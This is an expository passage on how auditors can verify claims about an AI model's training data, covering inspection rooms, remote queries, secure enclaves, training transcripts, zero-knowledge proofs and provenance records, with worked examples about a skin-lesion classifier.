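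An auditor checking coverage has to design a harder search than the publishers did. The publishers had the full text of every article and looked for the same text in the data. Nobody has a list of all the images of dark skin that ought to be there, so the auditor has to decide what each record shows. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the company's text as "a broad and diverse swath" from many sources. Finding six million news articles neither supports nor contradicts that description.

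An inspector in such a room can see every record on the machine, but has to trust the developer to have put the right data there. OpenAI offered the publishers the data "that it locates after a reasonable search". If the developer had made a commitment beforehand, the inspector could check the files against that commitment, but this would not show that the files included everything the developer trained on. In a lawsuit, the main safeguard against withholding data is the judge's power to punish it.

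In July 2026, the publishers asked the judge to use that power. OpenAI's lawyers had told the court in September 2024 that the company lacked tools to search the training data efficiently. The publishers allege that OpenAI had already searched for their content, and that this emerged only when a company witness testified for a second time in April 2026. The public version of the motion blacks out much of that testimony. OpenAI accuses the publishers of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), and points to the millions of dollars it spent on producing evidence. The motion was still pending in early September. Whoever is right, an auditor should start by asking the developer in writing what searches it has already run on its data and what they found.

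The same motion describes a sample that changed after the two sides had agreed on it. The sample was 20 million ChatGPT conversations rather than training data, but a sample of training records could change in the same way. According to the publishers, OpenAI replaced more than a million of the conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 after a processing error. It then used an AI tool to make over 19 billion redactions, after which the judge called the data "unusable". OpenAI later supplied a version with fewer redactions, and says the redactions protect its users. Even small substitutions can change what an auditor finds. In the dermatologist's sample of 1,000 images, swapping 30 pale-skin images for dark-skin ones would raise the dark-skin share from 12% to 15%.

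Courts can also order a developer to hand over data, not just allow its inspection. *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), from the law firm Debevoise, reports that one court ordered OpenAI to hand over a complete dataset in a suit by authors. The court sealed the dataset's size and technical details and required a security plan. Most auditors have no court order and must accept whatever access the developer offers.

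### Remote queries

A developer that does not want outsiders on its premises can let them send questions instead. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a demonstration of this method. OpenMined is a non-profit foundation that makes PySyft, a free software library for working with data that stay on someone else's computer. The research group EleutherAI acted as the developer and hosted a private training set of over 200,000 documents. Most of the text came from the web, and the UK AI Safety Institute contributed a non-public set rich in information about certain biological agents. The outside evaluator had to find out whether the data contained material on three fairly harmless agents, which stood in for dangerous ones.

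The evaluator first received mock data, invented records with the same structure as the real ones, and used them to write and test a search program. It then submitted the program to EleutherAI, which could approve it or ask for changes. EleutherAI ran the approved version on the real documents, and the search flagged roughly 60 of them. EleutherAI's staff read these before releasing anything, and gave the evaluator a summary instead of the documents.

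Because the institute's documents were known, the two organisations could measure how well the search had worked. The program ranked documents by how often they used a search term, with more weight for terms that are rare in the collection. Precision is the share of the returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant documents that the search returned. Since precision times the number returned and recall times the number present both equal the number of correct hits,

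$$\frac{\text{number returned}}{\text{number present}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}.$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published figures.

| Search term | Share of documents returned | Precision | Recall | Returned, relative to number present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.0 times |
| "influenza" | 0.03% | 0.21 | 0.57 | 2.7 times |
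| "RSV" | 0.03% | 0.11 | 0.60 | 5.5 times |

OpenMined wanted a yes-or-no answer, so a few false hits did little harm. An auditor of coverage wants a count, and the "RSV" search would have overstated it more than fivefold. The "subtilis" search gave the right total only because it missed about as many documents as it wrongly included. Without a list of the relevant documents, the evaluator could not have known which search had given the right total. OpenMined concluded that evaluators should measure the accuracy of their method before they submit it. Mock data are of little use for this, because they show a file's layout but not how skin-tone software performs on real close-ups of moles.

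In this arrangement the developer sees the auditor's question before answering it and the answer before releasing it. Both reviews have a legitimate purpose, because a carelessly written program might print patients' records, and even plain counts can identify someone. If a dataset has 41 melanoma patients with dark skin, and 40 once the auditor leaves out a particular village, then one such patient lives there. The developer can prevent this by limiting the number of queries or adding random noise to each answer. Noise of a few records makes no difference to a count of 60,000 images, but it would make the count unreliable for a group as small as the three entries of skin type VI in DermaSensor's training data.

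The same reviews let a dishonest developer reject a query that would embarrass it, run the program on a better dataset, or edit the result. An auditor can counter rejections by publishing a list of the queries it submitted and those the developer refused, but it has only the developer's word that the program ran on the right dataset and that the result is unedited. In their separate accounts of the project, OpenMined and EleutherAI both list as future work the need to assure evaluators that the query ran as specified and "based on the data promised for analysis".

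### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave can assure an auditor that a particular program produced an output, even though the developer owns the machine. The processor isolates part of its memory so that no other software on the machine, including the operating system, can read or alter it. When a program is loaded there, the processor computes a hash of it, called the measurement, which changes if even one line of the program changes. In a step called remote attestation, the processor signs a statement containing the measurement and the program's output, using a secret key that the manufacturer has certified. An auditor anywhere can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compare the measurement with that of a program whose code it has read. If both match, the auditor knows that this program produced the output.

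Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) built Laminator, a system that uses enclaves at each of four stages, from the training data to the finished model's answers. For the skin-lesion classifier, the stages would work as follows.

1. **The dataset enclave** reads the training images and their labels and works out the share with dark skin. It signs this share together with a hash of the dataset.
2. **The training enclave** reads a dataset, a description of the model's structure and the training settings, and trains the model. It signs the hash of the dataset together with the hash of the resulting model.
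3. **The metric enclave** runs the model on test data and signs its accuracy, with the hashes of the model and the test data. It can do the same for differences between groups.
4. **The inference enclave** runs the model in use. For each image that a hospital sends, it signs the hashes of the image, the model and the answer.

The auditor links these statements by comparing hashes. If the dataset hash in the first statement matches the one in the second, the developer trained the model on the data with the stated share. If the model hash in the second matches the one in the fourth, the hospital is using that model. A developer that measured the share on a folder with 50,000 extra images and then trained without them would produce two different dataset hashes. If the developer quietly replaced the model, the model hash in the fourth statement would not match the one in the second.

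Someone still has to read the programs. A training script could load all 450,000 images, so that the hashes match, and then skip the extra 50,000. The signature would still be valid, because it certifies only that this script ran. Laminator relies on a trusted endorser to examine each enclave's code and certify which facts that enclave may attest. In the prototype, the researchers wrote these endorsements directly into the auditor's software.

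#### What it costs

Hashing the files and signing the results take little time compared with measuring the data or training the model. Duddu and colleagues tested Laminator on census records, film reviews and small photographs of faces. For a training set of 11,852 faces, measuring the share of each race or sex took about 54 seconds, nearly all of it for preparing the images, and Laminator added 1.1 seconds, or 2%. Training the larger of two face models took 644 minutes, and Laminator added 1.4 seconds. The highest overhead for any training run was 0.32%, on the smallest model, which trained in 11 seconds.

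The overhead is high for single answers, because a hardware signature takes 23 to 32 milliseconds however small the job. It was 3,955% for the smallest model, which needs less than a millisecond per answer, and 40% to 369% for the other five. The researchers propose a faster method, in which the enclave creates its own signing key when it starts, the hardware attests that key once, and the enclave signs each answer with it. This lowers the overhead to between 17% and 117%. Even without this method, a hospital that waits a second or two for a result would not notice an extra 30 milliseconds.

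These percentages compare the job with the same job in the same enclave without the hashes and signatures, so they don't include the slowdown from using an enclave at all. Ten passes through 11,852 pictures of 48 by 48 pixels took 644 minutes, which is a long time. At that rate, the invented developer would need about 15 days for 400,000 images of the same size, and useful photographs of moles are far larger. All the tests ran on an ordinary Intel processor, and the largest model had 14.7 million parameters. Developers train large models on graphics processors instead. Some of these, such as Nvidia's H100, can work together with an enclave, and Duddu and colleagues cite tests in which language models ran on them at comparable speed.

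#### Data in several places, and secret tests

The 400,000 images might never have been in one place. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model while each keeps its own records, so no single machine can count them all. In VerifiableFL, a system by Guo and colleagues, each participant's hardware enclaves attest the individual steps of its part of the training, and an auditor can check the record of these attestations against the developer's claim. The system uses the enclaves only to guarantee that the steps ran correctly and keeps no secrets in them, so an attacker who reads an enclave's memory finds no signing key to steal. With such a system, each clinic could attest its own number of dark-skin images and the auditor could add them up.

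Enclaves can also protect the auditor's secrets. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) put a developer's model and an auditor's test questions into the same enclave, so that neither side sees the other's material and both can trust the signed score. They built a prototype with the open model Llama 3.1. Their work concerns the behaviour of finished models, but the same method would fix a weakness of remote queries by letting an auditor run its own skin-tone software or search for duplicate images without first showing the developer how to evade it. The developer would then want a guarantee that the hidden program releases only a count, which a strict limit on output size could provide.

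#### Who owns the machine

Enclaves replace trust in the developer with trust in the processor's manufacturer, which certifies the signing keys. (Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this dependence but need far more computing.) The keys also have to stay secret. Duddu and colleagues point out that a leaked key would let its holder sign false attestations, whereas a leak of training data from an enclave would harm privacy but leave the attestations just as reliable. They leave protecting the keys to the manufacturers.

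Researchers with physical access to machines have forged attestations. A developer that trains in its own data centre has unlimited physical access and a reason to cheat. An attestation from such a machine still rules out an accidental mix-up of files, and forging one would take considerable skill, but an auditor should not treat it as proof that a determined developer hasn't cheated. The attestation is stronger evidence if the machine belongs to a cloud company with no stake in the result. The auditor then has to trust that company to keep the developer's staff away from the hardware, and needs evidence that the attestation came from one of the company's machines.

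#### What the signature covers

Even with perfect hardware, an attestation shows only that a certain program ran on certain bytes. Like a commitment, it doesn't show that the images are genuine. The dataset enclave counts the labels in the file, so it would include artificially darkened pictures in the share it signs. If a speech dataset listed one actor as fifty speakers of a rare dialect, the enclave would count fifty speakers. Duddu and colleagues assign such questions to outside certifiers, who would vouch for the origin of the data. An auditor could then combine their certificates with the enclave's signatures.

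Some datasets lack the labels an auditor would need to count. The researchers did not run the dataset enclave on the film reviews because the reviews include no information about who wrote them. Most web text lacks this information too, so a developer that claims to cover speakers of many dialects would have to label its documents before an auditor could check the claim.

An enclave can run any check that an auditor can write as a program, including labelling software. To correct for the software's mistakes, the auditor could combine an enclave with an inspection room. The enclave would run the software on all the images, sign the totals and draw a stratified sample, which a dermatologist would label in the room. She would catch wrong skin-type labels and perhaps some clumsy retouching. To find out whether the photographs show real patients, the auditor would have to ask the clinics that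 took them.

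## How can an auditor know the model was trained on the data that were checked?

An auditor who only counts records cannot tell whether the developer trained on them. The invented developer could add 50,000 images of dark skin to its 400,000 training images and never train on the additions. A random sample, an inspection or an enclave that counts labels would then each put the share of dark skin at about 15.6%, although it was only 5% in the images used for training.

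The finished model does not settle the matter, because its parameters contain no list of the records that shaped them. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, considers it impossible in general to work back reliably from a trained network to what happened during training. The evidence has to come from the training itself. The developer can keep a detailed log for the auditor to spot-check, or produce a cryptographic proof of each step. (Training inside an enclave also works, for an auditor who trusts the hardware.)

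### Training transcripts

In each step of training, the developer's software takes a batch of records, calculates how to change the model's parameters to reduce its error on those records, and makes the change. Developers routinely save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training. A training transcript consists of the checkpoints, the records in the order they were used, and the code and settings. An auditor who has the transcript can start from one checkpoint, repeat the steps that led to the next, and compare the result with the saved copy.

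Berghoff, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, proposed putting all this into a hash tree and signing the root. The auditor then repeats randomly chosen segments of the training and sees only the records used in those. A random draw can easily miss a few false segments, just as it can miss forged records. If five out of 2,500 segments are false and the auditor repeats 50, they will miss all five 90% of the time.

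In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning, which uses training transcripts to settle who owns a model. A thief would have to forge a transcript, so the method works if forging one takes more computation than training the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses a harder problem, called proof of training data, in which the developer did train the model but lies about the data and can use as much computing power as it likes.

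Since even an honest repetition differs slightly from the original, the auditor measures how far the repeated checkpoint $\hat W_i$ lies from the reported one $W_i$, relative to how far the parameters moved from the previous checkpoint $W_{i-1}$:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i\rVert}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert\right)}.$$

The segment passes if this ratio stays below a tolerance. Some honest developers will fail if the tolerance is strict, but loosening it leaves room for forgery.

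A developer free to choose the starting point could forge a transcript easily. It could start from parameters very close to those of the finished model and add a short, genuine run of training on a balanced dataset. It could also design or reorder the records so that each update pushes the parameters where it wants them. Choi and colleagues prevent both by taking these choices away. Training normally begins from random parameters and uses the records in random order, and software generates both from a number called the seed. Under their scheme the developer has to compute the seed from the dataset:

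$$s = H(c_1, c_2, \ldots, c_n, z), \qquad c_i = H(d_i).$$

$H$ is a hash function that takes its inputs joined end to end, $c_i$ is the hash of record $d_i$, and $z$ is a number the developer may choose in order to run several experiments. Changing a single pixel in one image changes the seed, and therefore the starting point and order. The auditor needs only the hashes of the records to recompute the seed.

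This makes it harder for the developer with the padded folder to pass it off as the training data. It cannot present the transcript of its 400,000-image run as a run on 450,000 images, because the order would not match the seed. It would have to compute the seed from all 450,000 images before training, follow the resulting order, and skip the extra 50,000 whenever they came up. Since the order is random, every segment would lack about a ninth of its images, and repeating any one segment should reveal that images were skipped. If the developer could choose the order, it could put all the unused images in 10 of the 90 segments, and an auditor who repeated five segments would miss all ten 55% of the time.

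### Data claimed but never used

Repeating segments takes a lot of computation. In the main experiment by Choi and colleagues, repeating one segment took an eighteenth of the computation used for the whole training run. They therefore looked for a test that needed less computation and could help the auditor choose which segments to repeat.

The test relies on a side effect of training. Just after a model has trained on a record, its error on that record is unusually low, and the effect then fades. Let $\mathcal L(d,W)$ be the error, or loss, of the model with parameters $W$ on record $d$. The memorisation of $d$ is the average loss on a set $D_v$ of records held out from training, minus the loss on $d$ itself:

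$$\mathcal M(d,W) = \mathbb E_{d'\in D_v}\big[\mathcal L(d',W)\big] - \mathcal L(d,W).$$

The auditor measures how much the model has memorised a record before and after a segment of training. If the developer used the record in that segment, memorisation should jump between the two measurements. The random seed determines which records the developer holds out, so the developer can't pick convenient ones.

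Choi and colleagues tried this on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorisation of each segment's text peaked at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, and testing 1% of the records was enough to see the pattern. The tests also exposed invented checkpoints. When the researchers joined parts of two training runs, the later checkpoints showed no trace of the text from before the join. When they filled the gap with averages of two real checkpoints, the expected peaks were missing. The tests used 1.3% as much computing as the training, assuming that running a model on a record takes a third of the computing needed to train on it. Repeating suspicious segments of the training takes additional computing.

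Coverage claims are most at risk from records that the developer declared but never used, and Choi and colleagues have a separate calculation for these. The auditor finds the cut-off below which a tenth of the held-out records' jumps lie. Of the declared records that the developer skipped, about 10% should also fall below it, but of those it used, far fewer should. If a fraction $\kappa$ of a segment is missing, the share of its declared records below the cut-off is

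$$F_{declared} = (1-\kappa)\,F_{used} + \kappa\,F_{held\text{-}out} \;\ge\; \kappa\,F_{held\text{-}out},$$

so the ratio $\lambda = F_{declared}/F_{held\text{-}out}$ is an upper limit on the missing fraction. Say that 1% of used records fall below the cut-off. If the developer used the whole segment, λ is 0.1, and if it skipped half, λ is 0.55.

The researchers trained GPT-2 with 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's text missing and compared the results with an honest run, using 20 different samples of 1% of the records. The ratio consistently separated the honest segments from the others, even when only 5% was missing. Because λ is only an upper limit, a high value does not prove that anything is missing, but the auditor can use it to choose which segment to repeat.

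An auditor could sharpen the test by running it on one group at a time. Only 11% of the images in the padded folder went unused overall, but 71% of its dark-skin images did (50,000 of 70,000). Comparing the folder's dark-skin images with held-out images of dark skin would make that gap much easier to see. Nobody appears to have tried this. Choi and colleagues tested only language models, most of which were trained for about one pass over their data. Developers of image classifiers typically make many passes over a smaller dataset, and the researchers warn that the test may need adjusting in such cases. They also found that the effect grows with model size and weakens towards the end of training.

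### Data used but never declared

A developer can also inflate a share by leaving records out of the declaration. The skin-lesion developer could train on all 400,000 images but declare only 130,000, including every image of dark skin, for a share of 15.4%. The memorisation test can't detect this, because the auditor has no copy of the undeclared images to test. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 50% more web text, or 5% computer code, to one segment, the test didn't detect the addition. But the parameters moved further than usual in that segment, and repeating it produced a different checkpoint. The skin-lesion developer would have hidden about two images for every one it declared, so repeating any segment should reveal the omission.

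The method misses modest additions to a few segments, so it can't yet detect a few copyrighted books or a planted backdoor. This matters less for claims about shares, because a thousand undeclared images of pale skin would lower a true share of 15% only to 14.96%.

The method also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because nobody can hash data that do not exist yet. The auditor receives the developer's data, parameters and code, and needs hardware that can repeat a segment of training. To protect confidentiality, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer hand over only hashes at first, and later bring the data and parameters to an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a similar plan,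 in which inspectors would re-run random samples of previously committed records in rooms with no network connection, and might switch to zero-knowledge proofs if these mature.

Choi and colleagues called their tests heuristics and invited others to break them. *OVIG* did so in 2026 by simulating a provider that steers training towards its own goal while staying within the auditor's limits. The simulated provider got past both proof-of-learning and the memorisation test in at least one setting each. OVIG's own method compares gradients, the calculated directions of change, between the original training and the auditor's repetition. Its tolerance was set by repeating honest training on different processors. The method caught every attack tested, rejected at most 1.1% of honest segments, and added 14.3% to the computing required. It is meant for further training of an existing model, and the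 auditors who repeat a segment see its data.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that runs on the developer's machine and logs every training step. Each log entry contains a hash of the batch and short fingerprints of the parameters before and after the step, computed by multiplying the parameters by fixed random vectors. The software chains the entries together so that nobody can alter one later, and it repeats a random 1% of the steps while training continues. A secret change to the parameters must either alter the fingerprint or affect a great many parameters, and the more parameters it affects, the more likely a repeated step is to catch it.

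In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system detected missing, substituted and added text, whereas the method of Choi and colleagues could not reliably detect additions. Training the 2-billion-parameter model with the system took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. Checking 1% of the training steps can expose a false coverage claim if the omissions affect many steps. With batches of 256, one pass over the padded folder takes 1,758 steps, and practically every batch would lack some images. If repeating a step always exposes a missing image, the developer would escape detection with probability $0.99^{1758}$, or about one in 50 million, but a developer who tampers with only ten steps would escape 90% of the time.

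The logging software is the weak point because it runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma scramble its code to hide the signing keys, and assume that the developer can't extract the keys or imitate the software, even with as much time as it wants to try. They also describe a version that replaces this assumption with a cryptographic proof, but it would be slower.

### Proving a share without showing the data

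*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as one that shows a developer trained a model correctly on a committed dataset, without revealing anything else about the model or the dataset. A zero-knowledge proof of a group's share of the data is simpler, and it shows how such proofs work.

Give each of the 400,000 images a flag $f$, which is 1 for dark skin and 0 otherwise. Add blank entries with a flag of 0 until there are $2^{19}$, or 524,288, so that 19 binary digits can number them all. The developer commits to the flags and claims that

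$$\sum_{b\in\{0,1\}^{19}} f(b) = 60{,}000.$$

The standard tool for such sums is the sumcheck protocol, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes as one of the main building blocks of proofs about neural networks.

1. Both sides treat $f$ as a polynomial in 19 variables, so that it has a value for any numbers and not only for 0 and 1. They calculate in a finite field, where results wrap around at a very large prime.
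2. The developer sends a polynomial $g_1(x)$, which should equal the sum with the first digit replaced by $x$. The auditor checks that $g_1(0)+g_1(1)=60{,}000$, picks a random number $r_1$, and asks the developer to prove that the remaining sum equals $g_1(r_1)$.
3. They do the same for the other 18 digits. In the end the auditor needs only one value of $f$, at a random point, and the developer proves that value from its commitment.

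If the true total is not 60,000, the developer has to send a false polynomial in the first round. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so the false one almost certainly has the wrong value at a random $r_1$, and the developer must then defend a new false sum. In a field of about $2^{256}$ elements, the chance that a false total gets through all 19 rounds is less than one in $10^{75}$. Another proof confirms that every flag is 0 or 1, since otherwise the developer could give one image a flag of 40,000. Partial sums would leak some information, so the zero-knowledge version hides them, as Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *zkLoRA*.

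Like an enclave's signature, the proof covers the flags as they stand, right or wrong.

### ZkAudit

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a two-stage system that combines proofs about data with proofs of training.

In the first stage, the developer publishes commitments to its training records and must use the records in an order set by a public source of random numbers. The developer trains the model, proves batch by batch that each change to the parameters follows from the committed records, and publishes a commitment to the final parameters. In the second stage, an auditor can send any function of the data and parameters, such as "the share of images labelled type V or VI". The developer computes the answer and proves that it comes from the committed data and model.

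A developer with the padded folder would have to commit to the same 450,000 images for both stages, and could not produce the first proof if it had skipped 50,000 of them. Unlike the answer to a remote query, the answer in the second stage comes with proof that the developer used the committed data and did not edit the result. The developer can still refuse to answer a question.

The researchers tested ZkAudit on three image datasets, including one of 15,557 skin images showing 23 diseases. The proofs require whole-number arithmetic instead of the usual decimals, which lowered the skin model's accuracy only slightly, from 39.0% with ordinary training to 38.5%. They tried the demographic audit on 1,020 photographs of flowers, which involves the same calculation as photographs of people, and it cost $108. At the same rate per image, auditing 400,000 images would cost about $42,000. Most of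 that should be the cost of running a neural network on every image, so counting labels the developer has already committed to would be much cheaper.

Proving the training takes more computation. For a small image model of 3.5 million parameters, proving training on one image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. At that rate, one machine would need seven months to four years to prove one pass over 400,000 images. The auditor can check each proof in a hundredth of a second. ZkAudit does not detect manipulated records, and it reveals the model's structure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) adds that proofs of training generally disclose the training procedure, often a trade secret, because the auditor has to know which procedure to check.

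Before ZkAudit, researchers had built proofs of this kind for simpler models. Confidential-PROFITT (2022), by Shamsabadi and colleagues, lets a developer prove that it used a fair procedure to train a decision tree, a model made of a series of yes-or-no questions. The proof concerns how the training treats different groups, so a developer could produce it even if the data contained very few members of one group.

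A developer can commit to a dataset with the right share of dark-skin images and still underuse them in training. For example, it could use each of 60,000 dark-skin images once and each of 340,000 pale-skin images ten times. Dark skin would then appear in 15% of the dataset but only 1.7% of the images in the training batches. A fixed training order, as in ZkAudit, prevents this if it treats all records alike. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the developer commits to quotas for the data sources and proves how many records from each source it used in each pass. A quota by skin type could work the same way. In the paper's tests, each training step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, and a final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes covered the whole run.

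### How large a model can a developer prove?

A proof system has to turn every multiplication in a training step into equations in a finite field and commit to every intermediate result. Xia and colleagues put the total at about 2.9 terabytes for one step on a language model with 7 billion parameters. Graphics processors are built for fast, approximate arithmetic and lose most of their advantage on exact calculations with very large numbers.

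Proofs that cover changes to all of a model's parameters have so far been limited to networks of about 10 million parameters. The best-documented system, Kaizen (2024), takes 882 seconds to prove each training step on an image network of 10.1 million parameters, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days to prove. *zkDL* (2023), which describes itself as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training, takes less than a second per step at about the same size, according to Liu and Sharma. But Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that neither system handles softmax, the function that most classifiers use to turn scores into probabilities.

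Proofs are feasible for much larger models when most of the parameters stay fixed. A common way to adapt a language model is to freeze it and train a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. Liao and colleagues prove every step of adapter training for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues report that these proofs take 122 to 249 seconds per step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, a run of 1,000 steps takes nearly three days to prove, which a developer might accept for a medical or legal product. The proof covers only the data used to train the adapter. A company that adapts an existing language model to a rare dialect can prove which texts it added, but not how much of the dialect was in the original model's training data.

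Auditors cannot yet verify what data the largest models were trained on. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that the problem is solvable, but acknowledges that no technical means of verifying such training exists yet, so regulators who set thresholds for computing power rely on what developers report.

zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues, October 2026) avoids the computation needed to prove training by having the developer prove a finished language model's loss on test texts. The auditor chooses the texts only after the developer has committed to the model's parameters, so the developer can't adjust the model to them. The amount of computation doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a text of 512 tokens, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13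 billion, and the auditor checks the proof in under half a second. These times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations, not timings of a complete proof.

zkLLMPoT, short for a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models, certifies how a model behaves. Its proof does not use the training data, so it cannot show which data produced the model. A similar system for image models could prove that the classifier's error on dark skin is no higher than on pale skin, using photographs that the auditor picked after the commitment. A hospital might value that more than the 15% figure. But the proof would not verify the claim about the data, because a model trained on 5% dark skin could pass and one trained on 15% could fail.

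### From the audited model to the one in use

A transcript or proof applies to one set of parameters, and the developer might give customers a different set. If the customer receives the model as a file, comparing hashes is enough to check for this. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed statements that list the versions of the datasets, code and settings, along with the hash of the released file. A hospital can compute the hash of its copy and compare it with the one in the statement. The signature doesn't show that the listed data produced the file, so the auditor's evidence about the training should refer to the same hash.

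A hospital that uses a remote service has no model file to check. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues note in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) that customers also cannot feasibly rerun a large model themselves to check its answers. An audit by Gao and colleagues, cited in *One Token Is Enough* (2026), found that a third of the services offering Meta's open Llama models gave answers that deviated from those of the published parameters.

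A cooperative developer can attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. The systems that Xia and colleagues list vary widely in speed. One of them, zkLLM, needs 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed a text of 2,048 tokens, while Attestable, a commercial system, handles 53 tokens a second with a 31-billion-parameter model. The skin-lesion classifier would be much smaller than either model, and proving an answer takes less computation than proving a training step. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes TOPLOC, a method that needs less computation, in which the service supplies hashes of the model's intermediate results. These hashes tolerate small rounding differences but change if someone swaps the model. An enclave that signs each answer would serve the same purpose.

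An auditor can check a service without the developer's help by comparing answers. Model equality testing, which Gao and colleagues developed, tests whether the service and a reference copy of the model give answers to the same prompts that follow the same distribution. With about ten answers per prompt, it detected altered models 77.4% of the time in the median case. As *From Models to Services* points out, this requires the reference model's parameters. Outsiders don't have these for a closed model, so they can only check whether the service has changed since they last tested it.

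An auditor who has inspected a closed model can more easily check whether the live service runs the same model. During the inspection, the auditor could record the classifier's scores for a few hundred images that the developer can't keep, and later send the same images to the live service from an ordinary customer's account. If the developer had since trained a new version on other data, most of the scores would differ.

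Scores can differ even when the developer is honest. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) defines a served model as a combination of parameters, arithmetic precision and service settings, and a provider may switch between combinations for ordinary technical reasons. *CertClaim* (2026) criticises existing tests for assuming that a service never changes, even though providers make legitimate updates. The auditor should therefore require the developer to announce each change and say what it involved. The auditor only needs to record new reference scores after a change in precision, but the developer has to provide new evidence about the data after retraining.

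## What can records of where the data came from establish?

A cryptographic proof can tie a model to 400,000 image files even if none of them shows a real patient. To find out whether the patients exist, an auditor has to go to the clinics, or to records that they and the developer kept. Such records are generally called provenance. W3C's *PROV-DM*, a web standard, defines provenance as information about the people, activities and things involved in producing data, which helps others judge how far to trust the data.

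A full record of one hospital's images would give the dates, the cameras, the patients' consent and the way staff assigned skin types. It would also list what the developer did to the images afterwards, such as cropping them, removing blurred ones or adding copies.

### Datasheets, standards and signatures

The best-known record of this kind is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues modelled on the sheets that come with electronic parts. Its writer answers set questions about why the dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected and processed it, and what it is suitable for. Hugging Face, a large website for sharing datasets and models, uses a similar document called a dataset card. The OSAI Index rates how open AI models are, partly by whether a datasheet exists. A datasheet is a natural place for a coverage claim, but as Duddu and colleagues point out, readers have to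 trust the developer for everything in it.

Reading datasheets one by one is impractical when a model has hundreds of source datasets. Croissant, a format that the industry group MLCommons introduced in 2024, records similar details so that software can read them. Hugging Face automatically generates Croissant files for many datasets.

Companies that buy and sell data have developed their own standards. According to the privacy association IAPP, the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of 19 large companies, proposed eight standards. Bobbit's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the areas they cover: source, lineage (what has happened to the data), legal rights, privacy, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. In March 2025 the standards body OASIS (2025) announced a committee to develop the standards further, with support from Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat. OASIS's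 *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened the committee's draft of 7 May 2026 to public comment until 12 June. DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 5181* (2026) shows that a separate international standard reached its final draft in July.

IBM tested the alliance's standards on its own data. *How IBM is gaining operational efficiency through enhanced data provenance transparency* (Montgomery, 2024) reports that the time needed to clear a dataset for use fell by 58% for other companies' data and 62% for IBM's own. IBM changed other processes during the same eight months, so the standards may not account for the whole drop, and faster clearance doesn't mean the records are true. The field that names the data's issuer is more useful to an auditor, because some companies republish other people's data as their own.

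None of the eight areas covers how many people from each group are in the data, so a developer could complete every field on Bobbit's list without telling the auditor anything about skin type.

Signatures make a record harder to alter. In a signed manifest, the supplier lists the hash of every file it delivered and signs the list. Content credentials are signed details attached to a single picture or video that record which device or program made it and how it was later edited. If a clinic's camera had signed its photographs, an auditor could tell them from pictures that someone had darkened with software. But a clinic cannot add a camera's signature to photographs it took years ago, and the signature would not verify a patient's skin type.

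How finely the record divides the data also matters. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) fills in 31 fields for each language rather than once for the whole collection. It also records separately whether a native speaker reviewed the text, since people sometimes correct translations carefully and leave native writing unreviewed. An auditor of the skin-lesion classifier should likewise ask for a separate record of the dark-skin images, which might all come from one hospital and one camera.

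### How good are the public records?

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, has checked the records of thousands of public datasets. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 widely used collections. They noted the licence listed for each dataset on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three sites for sharing code and data. They then searched the creators' pages and papers for a licence that covered the data and not just the accompanying code. The sites listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets, and the search reduced this to 30%.

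The audit also found the sites' licence information too permissive for 29% of the datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. Those rates include datasets whose restrictive licence the site had left out. If we count only licences that a site stated, the audit's figures give about 9%, 16% and 2%. Contributors had often mistaken the code's licence for the data's.

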